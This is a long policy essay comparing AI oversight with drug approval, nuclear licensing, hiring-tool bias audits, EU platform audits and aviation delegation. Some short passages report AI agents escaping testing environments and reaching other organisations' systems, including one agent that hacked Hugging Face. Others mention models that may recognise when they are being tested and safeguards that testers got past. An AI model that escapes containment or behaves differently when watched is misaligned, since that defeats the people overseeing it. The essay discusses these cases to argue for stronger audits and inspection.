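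Rogers's results also suggest that a government could compromise by requiring approval while a type of system is new and relaxing the rule once people understand how such systems fail. Officials who relax the rule too early would give up some safety, but they are at least as likely to relax it too late. The FDA took nearly a decade to ease its rules on soft contact lenses, so an AI law might need to set a date on which each approval requirement expires unless the authority can justify keeping it.

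## Do medicines and nuclear power show that prior approval works?

Drug approval shows that a state agency can keep dangerous products off the market and make companies produce evidence they otherwise wouldn't. But it also makes new drugs slower and more expensive to develop, and economists have disagreed for fifty years about whether patients gain overall. Nuclear licensing has coincided with a good safety record in the United States, where companies have built few reactors in recent decades. Either approach would be much better suited to approving a narrow AI tool, or testing a frontier model for one named danger, than to certifying that a frontier model is safe in general.

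### How drug approval grew

The first American drug law, passed in 1906, let officials inspect medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the syrup without checking whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe.

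Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how limited that law was. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject its application within 60 days. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and practically nobody supervised the tests on people.

Thalidomide, a sedative, exposed the weakness of those rules. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had blocked its sale in the United States because she thought the testing inadequate. Seidman attributes the veto's success partly to luck and unusual courage. Meanwhile, doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and about 20,000 American patients had taken the drug. Ten babies were born with deformities to women who took the tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was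 experimental.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked. It also ended automatic approval after 60 days. The paperwork grew. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

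The exemption for testing in the EU's AI Act may leave a gap like the one Congress closed in 1962.

Today a company first tests a new compound on animals and then asks to begin human trials. Phase I checks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, while Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits the results to the FDA, which aims to decide within six months for a priority drug and ten months for most others. After approval, the agency can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

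The FDA has much less control over a drug after approving it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Congress had strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale in a 2007 law. But a review of 560 drugs, summarised in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, found no overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier. An AI authority should therefore be wary of approving a system on the promise of later tests.

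### What did the 1962 law cost?

American and foreign companies introduced 233 drugs with new active compounds in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall the 1962 law had caused. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with demand, measured by things like the number of prescriptions, and then forecast how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. The forecast was far above the actual number, and he attributed the entire difference to the new law.

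Peltzman also estimated that the change saved consumers about $100 million a year by keeping them from buying ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because competition was weaker. He put the net loss at $250–350 million a year. His figures for safety were far more speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent.

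Grabowski and colleagues point out a weakness in Peltzman's method, which treats everything that changed around 1962 as an effect of the law. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors, who might have become more cautious regardless of the law, and better toxicology was making tests more expensive.

The $100 million saving is open to doubt too. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs, sales would have fallen as the doctors learned from experience, and he found little sign of this. But a doctor whose patient recovers can't easily tell whether the drug was responsible, so steady sales are poor evidence that it worked. Peltzman had better support from three sets of expert ratings, which put the share of ineffective new drugs below 10% both before and after the law.

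The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But this depended on which count was used, since four FDA assessments from the early 1970s put the number of important drugs introduced in 1959 at anywhere from 4 to 21.

Grabowski and colleagues found a better comparison in Britain, which didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and had seen the thalidomide disaster firsthand. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a third in Britain and a sixth in the United States. The team estimated that tighter regulation had multiplied the average cost of an American drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

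This estimate is more convincing than Peltzman's. If anything it understates the effect, because the team treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963. However, the British data cover only two years before the American law changed, which is a short baseline. Some of the higher cost per drug also wasn't waste, because it paid for trials that showed doctors which drugs worked.

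### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the individual drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, rather than the totals, and found that American patients waited longer for many useful ones or never got them. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. A 1979 article, *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain.

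The FDA's defence was that Americans had access to every valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman observes that this is almost true by definition, because the FDA decided what counted as known. Its head of drugs later retracted the claim before a Senate committee.

Still, some of the lag came from how the FDA ran its reviews. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs distrusted everything companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. It then removed some of the bottlenecks, and Wardell acknowledged in 1974 that it had improved markedly, with the 1962 law still in force. An AI authority could have the same problem if a single reviewer can hold up a whole class of systems and nobody has to justify the delay.

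Not every missing drug was a loss, either. Practolol, a heart drug that critics often cited, could help some patients with asthma who couldn't take the American alternative, but Britain later withdrew it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes.

Congress also made it safer for FDA officials to withhold approval than to grant it. The agency's commissioner complained in the 1970s that he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by an approved drug can testify, but those who would have benefited from a delayed one usually don't know it. Officials who approve AI systems would face the same imbalance, unless AI companies complained more loudly about delays than patients did.

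### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA accepted target deadlines for its reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the deadlines had led it to rush approvals. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with all the others, and counted those that the FDA later withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind.

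After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so small errors in the data matter. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, and said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too.

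The FDA denied that it approved drugs before it was ready. "We have the option of denying approval altogether", its drug chief Janet Woodcock said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Reviewers probably spend longer on drugs that worry them, so those drugs could be approved closer to the deadline and have more safety problems later, even if nobody rushed.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more safety problems after approvals just before a deadline. They suggest that officials hurry the last stage of a review, when they should be settling the label and the risk-management plan. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, cleaned the data, added factors that the earlier team had left out, and found that the link between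 deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but the objection about omitted factors is reasonable.

More recent research avoids some of this difficulty by looking at informal deadlines. A Cato Institute brief (2021) reports that agencies screen drugs less strictly at the end of a month or year. The date has little to do with how worrying a drug is, so time pressure is a more plausible explanation. The brief suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some of those made in busy periods a second time before the drugs go on sale.

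I would not treat the 15% and 5% as a measure of the harm deadlines cause. But the evidence is enough to worry about a 30-day AI review, in which a late discovery would leave reviewers little time to investigate. The law should at least specify whether a developer may release the model if the deadline passes without a decision, as drug companies could before 1962.

### Nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a reactor in two ways. Under Part 50 of its rules, a company first gets a permit to build the plant and later needs a separate licence to operate it, so it can spend billions of dollars on construction before it knows whether it may run the plant. Under Part 52, the NRC makes more of the decision before construction. It can certify a standard design for use at many sites, and can grant a single licence to build and operate a plant. It then checks that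 the finished plant matches what it approved.

Once the plant is running, the NRC normally posts at least two full-time resident inspectors there, who watch tests and repairs and read the operators' records. They can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that years of corrosion from leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

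The safety record is nevertheless good. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, had no detectable effect on public health. It is hard to say how much licensing contributed to this record. Severe accidents are so rare that even a fairly good regulator, rather than a very good one, could go decades without one, and operators have their own reasons to avoid destroying a plant.

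NuScale, a developer of small nuclear reactors, spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work getting one design certified, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent about 4,000 requests for more information. NuScale kept changing the design during the review, including valves in the emergency cooling system, and each change required more checking. Both sides also lost time because the rules didn't clearly define a "credible" event, meaning one likely enough that the design must deal with it. Prior approval for AI could face both problems, because AI developers change their products more often than NuScale did and "unacceptable risk" is no clearer than "credible event".

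The NRC certified NuScale's reactor design in January 2023. NuScale's first customer cancelled its plant that November because of rising costs. By then, NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version that needed its own approval.

But licensing is only part of the reason the United States has built so few reactors. The two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original price. Most of the delay came after the NRC licensed them in 2012, as the builders struggled with construction. Cheap natural gas also made new reactors less attractive.

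Washington has tried to speed up the process since 2024. The ADVANCE Act of that year cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for their own reviews. An executive order in May 2025 set a limit of 18 months for reviewing a new reactor, and the NRC has since completed Part 53, a set of rules written for advanced designs that the older rules fit badly. Dave and colleagues object that Part 53 changes what reviewers examine but leaves the slow exchange of documents as it was. They want AI agents to handle most of that exchange, and estimate that this would shorten a 42-month review to 15 months. (They designed the system themselves and have tried it only in a pilot.)

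It is too early to tell whether the reforms will lead to more reactors or weaker reviews. The 18-month limit could create the same pressure that critics see in the FDA's deadlines, and any harm would be harder to detect because there are fewer decisions to study.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on six often overlooked conditions. A frontier model meets about half of them, on the evidence available in 2026. A narrow tool, such as the AI triage system, fails different conditions from those a frontier model fails.

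| Condition | Frontier model | Narrow AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | Partly; versions and safeguards keep changing | Yes, until an update |
| Identifiable firms | Yes, except for people who modify open models | Mostly, through their customers |
| Measurable risks | Only for a few named dangers | Yes, if someone collects the data |
| Visible testing | No | Only for trials in places such as hospitals |
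| Visible development | Largely, because training needs huge data centres | No, but sales are visible |
| Manageable industry | Yes, for now | Depends on the sector |

A drug is easy to identify because its molecule is the same in every pill. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the original Fable 5 and the Fable re-released with a new filter all shared one underlying model, so an authority could reasonably count them as one product, two or three. Carpenter and Ezell add that outsiders can change a model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Evidence about one version may then not apply to another, whereas the FDA can combine data from thousands of patients who took the same drug. A triage tool has this problem only when its maker updates it.

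Frontier AI developers are easy to identify. When the EU's AI Office wanted to ask about security in August, it knew which ones to write to. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms. They point out that drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they will need its approval for their next product. This incentive should be even stronger for a developer that releases a model every few months, but it is weak for a start-up with a single hiring tool. Doctors can notice and report a bad product that a small medical firm sells to their hospital, but no comparable profession monitors hiring tools.

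Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of measuring AI's risks perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug reviewers know that many medicines harm the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability from a large trial. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the risk of losing control of a frontier model. Testers can only try situations they have thought of, much as officials' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Hacking is easier to test for, but official testers still missed the Amazon bypass of Fable. An authority can measure the risk of a triage tool by counting the emergencies it missed, provided hospitals keep the records.

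The comparison with medicines seems weakest to me on testing. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and hospitals, so a company can hardly run one in secret, but AI developers can keep their tests private. Last summer's incidents became public because the models reached other organisations' systems.

This is a reason to station resident inspectors at frontier AI developers, as in nuclear power. There are about as few of these developers as there are nuclear operators, and an inspector working inside the company could see which tests it runs and how it contains its models. The inspector would need technical skill and a legal right to enter the company's premises. The AI Act does not give the AI Office that right for overseeing models.

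Large training runs are easier for regulators to detect, because they use so much computing power that data centres could report them. These reports wouldn't reveal a small amount of retraining, or a project in a country that doesn't cooperate. Secret development also matters more for AI than for medicines, because thieves could copy a model that fails a review and use it anyway, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused.

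Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for prior approval may not yet exist in frontier AI, but that governments could create some of them. They favour learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. Europe, which long had weaker drug rules than the United States, moved towards the American standard over time, so competition between countries does not always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if governments learn gradually, the worst harm may come before they know how to prevent it. In the United States, Congress passed both of its big drug laws after a disaster.

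### A gate for the model and another for its uses

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes adapting the FDA's approach to regulate foundation models, also called general-purpose models. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices.

Under the proposal, developers would have to notify a regulator before a large training run and document their data and the model's abilities. They would then need approval, including an outside audit, before putting the model on the market. A company using the model in a critical or high-risk field would need a second approval from that field's existing regulator, which would decide by level of risk. After release, developers and users would report incidents and near misses, and companies would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

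If the triage tool were built on OpenAI's model, one regulator would have examined the model, and the medicines regulator would examine how well the tool recognised urgent patients. The second review is easier and more likely to reveal that a model good at conversation was bad at triage.

The problem of measurement also affects the first review. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that the FDA's methods, which judge a device in a narrow context, may miss unexpected abilities and risks to society. It also warns that regulators may depend too much on the industry's expertise. It suggests simpler procedures for small firms with few users, to limit the burden on them. That makes sense for a modest chatbot, but it would be dangerous if the firm's model could help make a biological weapon.

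A change to OpenAI's model could make the triage tool's test results out of date, so the two reviews also have to stay connected. The proposal would require developers to tell the companies that use their models about planned and foreseeable changes. That would give the triage company time to test again, but only if it could keep using the old version until the new one had passed.

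## Have legally required AI audits worked?

A government that isn't ready to approve AI systems in advance can require companies to have them audited instead. The two best-documented laws of this kind have had disappointing results. New York City's law on hiring tools has produced few audits, and nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. The EU's law on large online platforms produces audits every year, but the auditors mostly check procedures, and platforms have ignored some of their recommendations. Required audits of frontier developers haven't started yet, but Illinois will require them from 2028.

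### How an audit proceeds

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and hires an outside auditor. They first agree on the scope, such as which version of the tool and which jobs the audit covers. They then need criteria for what counts as a failure. The auditor gets access to the tool and whatever else the audit requires, runs tests, and reports the findings. Finally, the employer fixes the problems or explains why it won't, and somebody checks that any fixes worked.

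Auditors can examine very different things. An audit of a model tests what the model can do, as when government testers tried to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. An audit of an application tests how well a finished product does its job, for example whether the hiring tool treats men and women alike. An audit of a company's safety procedures checks whether the company looks for dangers and acts on what it finds. A company with excellent procedures can still have a biased tool, and a company whose tool is fair now may have no way to notice if that changes.

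Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that an assessor should examine a system and the process that produced it, which they call "assurance", a term from accounting. Their assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, rates each stage of the system's development against good practice, and recommends improvements. The team tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The trial was small, and the team acknowledges that only longer and larger studies could show whether such assessments improve systems.

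### What can an auditor see?

An auditor who sees only outputs can send the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's first name. Consistent differences in their scores are good evidence of bias, regardless of the company's policies. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the tool is unbiased, because the auditor has tried only some of the possible applications. The auditor also can't tell why the tool scores people as it does, or whether employers are using the same version.

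An auditor with access to a model's weights can search more thoroughly for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain a copy to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. The auditor can also look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, although current methods can't rule this out. But the auditor can't learn from the weights how many bad test results the company threw away, or whether recruiters ever overrule a hiring tool.

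An auditor needs incident logs to see what went wrong after release, and access to engineers who can explain who decided to release the product and what they knew. But the auditor depends on the company for the records. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X, the social media platform, told its first EU auditor that it had separately assessed risks from its use of data but never provided the assessment. An auditor who can also test the system has some protection, because the test results may contradict the company's documents.

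Laws that require AI audits often leave the parties to agree on what the auditor can access. New York City's rules specify what a bias audit must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their hiring tools from software companies, so an employer's auditor usually can't see the training data or the code.

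### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers in the city from using an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

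The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio of a group} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 39 of 150 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% for men and 26% for women. The women's impact ratio is 26/30, or about 0.87, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

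Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, and for these the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the discrimination that matters most. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between those shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them are men.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that missing data was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 39 out of 200, and their impact ratio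 to 0.65. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, women would become the most-selected group, and the men's ratio would be about 0.67.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the published audits that included the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8, though this is unlikely because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When the team assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%, so a published ratio of 0.87 is still not reassuring.

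Some audits barely examined the employer's tool. The law lets employers pool their data with that of other firms using the same software, so an audit can include little or nothing about the employer that publishes it. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people. Another said tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for most applicants.

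### Why did so few employers publish audits?

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't prove widespread lawbreaking, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the score. A missing audit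 could mean that the employer broke the law, that the law didn't apply, or that the employer had no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't cover them.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only after someone applied. But Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies. Nearly all of these companies presumably use software that helps sort applications.

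Employers also had a good reason to keep quiet. An audit showing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, which *Null Compliance* calculates at up to $547,500 a year. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. So the published results are probably better than the real ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. (Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, but an audit contains many ratios, so a single low one is enough to put it in that group.)

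Some employers responded by stopping their use of the tools. One told the Cornell team that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported other cases. It's unclear whether applicants benefited, because the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to audit them.

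### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints, and it received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff called New York City's 311 hotline, pretending to have a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline might not have helped much, because applicants who are rejected by email rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

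The department had also looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, over matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had not used its formal workbook for these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so nobody checked the employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

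The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it agreed to carry out ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits.) But it refused to study why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. I find the refusals more telling than the promises, because a better hotline is of little use if hardly anyone has enough information to call it, and the department could have started with the Comptroller's 17 leads.

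After three years, nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference. In 2026 the city council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut drew on the New York law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027, but kept only the notices and dropped the compulsory audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When someone sues, Connecticut's courts may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, which reduces the risk to employers of testing and finding some.

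### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it clear who must be audited, because the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on the company's compliance with each duty. A company that doesn't follow one of the auditor's recommendations must explain why.

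Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every company except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion. In the second round, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms most often failed at the fairly simple duty of promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. KPMG counted negative opinions on this duty in 43% of the second round's reports.

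The improvement may be real, but the figures, which also come from KPMG, aren't enough to show it. In each round the three shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the many duties on which an auditor gave no opinion. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. If auditors withhold their opinion where a platform is most likely to be breaking the law, the share of negative opinions falls even if platforms comply no better than before.

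In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) sees no legal basis for these gaps. The act requires auditors to assess compliance, with no exception for duties under investigation. Albert suspects that the audit firms fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Their worry is understandable, but an audit that leaves out the duties under investigation is not much use to a regulator.

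Holznagel's other main criticism concerns the criteria. The act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently", which someone has to define before anyone can test for them. EY agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook, that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and it used Meta's own definitions where it had them. Meta had decided, for example, that handling a user's complaint in a "timely" way meant within 72 hours. An auditor can check accurately whether a company meets its own deadline and still miss that the deadline is too generous. (Publishing the definitions is useful in itself, since outsiders can now dispute them.)

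The problem is worst for the act's broadest duty, which requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, such as those to public health or elections. Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process for doing so, not whether the platform had missed a risk. They also avoided the algorithms that choose what people see. In its YouTube audit, EY wrote that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. This is surprising because those algorithms are among the main reasons people worry about platforms, and the act requires auditors to have the technical skill to examine them.

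FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave opinions even on duties that the Commission was investigating, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and its use of data contributed to risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. The act allows companies to change auditors, and doing so regularly can protect auditors' independence, but BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation, including those on which FTI's opinion had been negative.

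The third round began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the company again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site. Most platforms now also compare their child-protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which should make it harder for auditors to rely on a company's own definitions. Pornhub's case shows that a negative audit still changes little until an authority acts on it.

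These audits will soon reach a leading AI company. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI must meet the act's strictest duties for it by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under the act. The auditor will have to judge how OpenAI handles risks such as illegal content, which depend heavily on how the model behaves. If the auditor declines to give an opinion on algorithms, as EY did for YouTube, the audit will cover very little.

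### The American laws of 2026

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check AI systems. A state agency must bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for them. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised the lawmakers.)

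California has so far regulated the auditors more than the companies they would audit. The register could discipline auditors effectively, because a firm removed from it can't work in the state, but only if officials are willing to remove firms for careless audits. How a developer would choose and pay its auditor, and what would happen after a bad finding, depends largely on standards the working groups have yet to produce.

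Illinois has gone further by requiring the audits themselves. SB 315, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) discusses alongside the California laws, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Because the duty falls on developers, they will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as platforms do in Europe. The Transparency Coalition lists the law's rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, but no special register or licence for auditors and no automatic penalty for a bad finding. A bad finding might therefore affect a developer mainly through publicity, or by giving officials evidence that the developer had broken another duty. Virginia may find its own way to discipline auditors, since a state commission there is considering how to license AI auditors.

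Illinois will probably avoid New York City's worst problem because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so none can easily claim that the law doesn't apply to it, and a missing audit will be obvious. Illinois is more likely to repeat Europe's problem with criteria. SB 315 requires each developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework would repeat what EY did with Meta's definitions, and a developer could pass the audit more easily by writing a weak framework.

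*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four assurance levels for stating how much an audit of a frontier developer proves. AVERI is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels would at least stop a company from presenting a brief look at one model as proof that the whole company is safe. The paper doesn't show that auditors can reach the higher levels, and nobody has yet done the continuous checking that the highest requires.

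A yearly audit also suits a company's procedures better than its models, because procedures change more slowly and a developer may have replaced a model before the report on it appears. Before an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, an auditor with access to the company's testing environment, logs and engineers might have noticed that an agent could get out of that environment.

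## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

Private assessors can do much of the testing of AI systems, but the company being tested should not choose them or control their pay. Employers in New York City and large platforms in Europe do both now. A public authority should keep the power to block a release, and it needs enough engineers of its own to recognise bad testing. Governments have already delegated similar checks in aviation, medical devices and finance, and each field had a disaster after officials relied on private work without examining it closely.

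The table compares three kinds of checker on independence, access and answerability. A checker is independent if it loses nothing by reporting a failure. It has access if it can see the system and its records without needing the company's permission, and it is answerable if somebody can overrule or remove it for doing the job badly.

| Checker | Independence | Expertise | Access | Answerability |
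|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Fairly good towards industry, weaker towards politicians | Limited by public pay | Strong, if a statute compels it | To ministers, legislators and courts |
| Industry body under public supervision | Weak, unless outsiders control the board | Strong, since it can pay market wages | Strong, if firms must join | To the supervising agency, if that agency pays attention |
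| Private assessor | Weak, if the client chooses and pays | Varies | Whatever the client or the law allows | Mostly through lawsuits and loss of accreditation |

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to check each part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to its own specialists. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing selects them and they report to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work when the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people supervised them.

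The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the extension, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

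Boeing's representatives had the expertise and access they needed, but not enough independence. In a 2016 internal survey that a U.S. House committee later disclosed, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But a larger FAA office might also have missed the danger, because Boeing hadn't told the right officials how much the software had changed.

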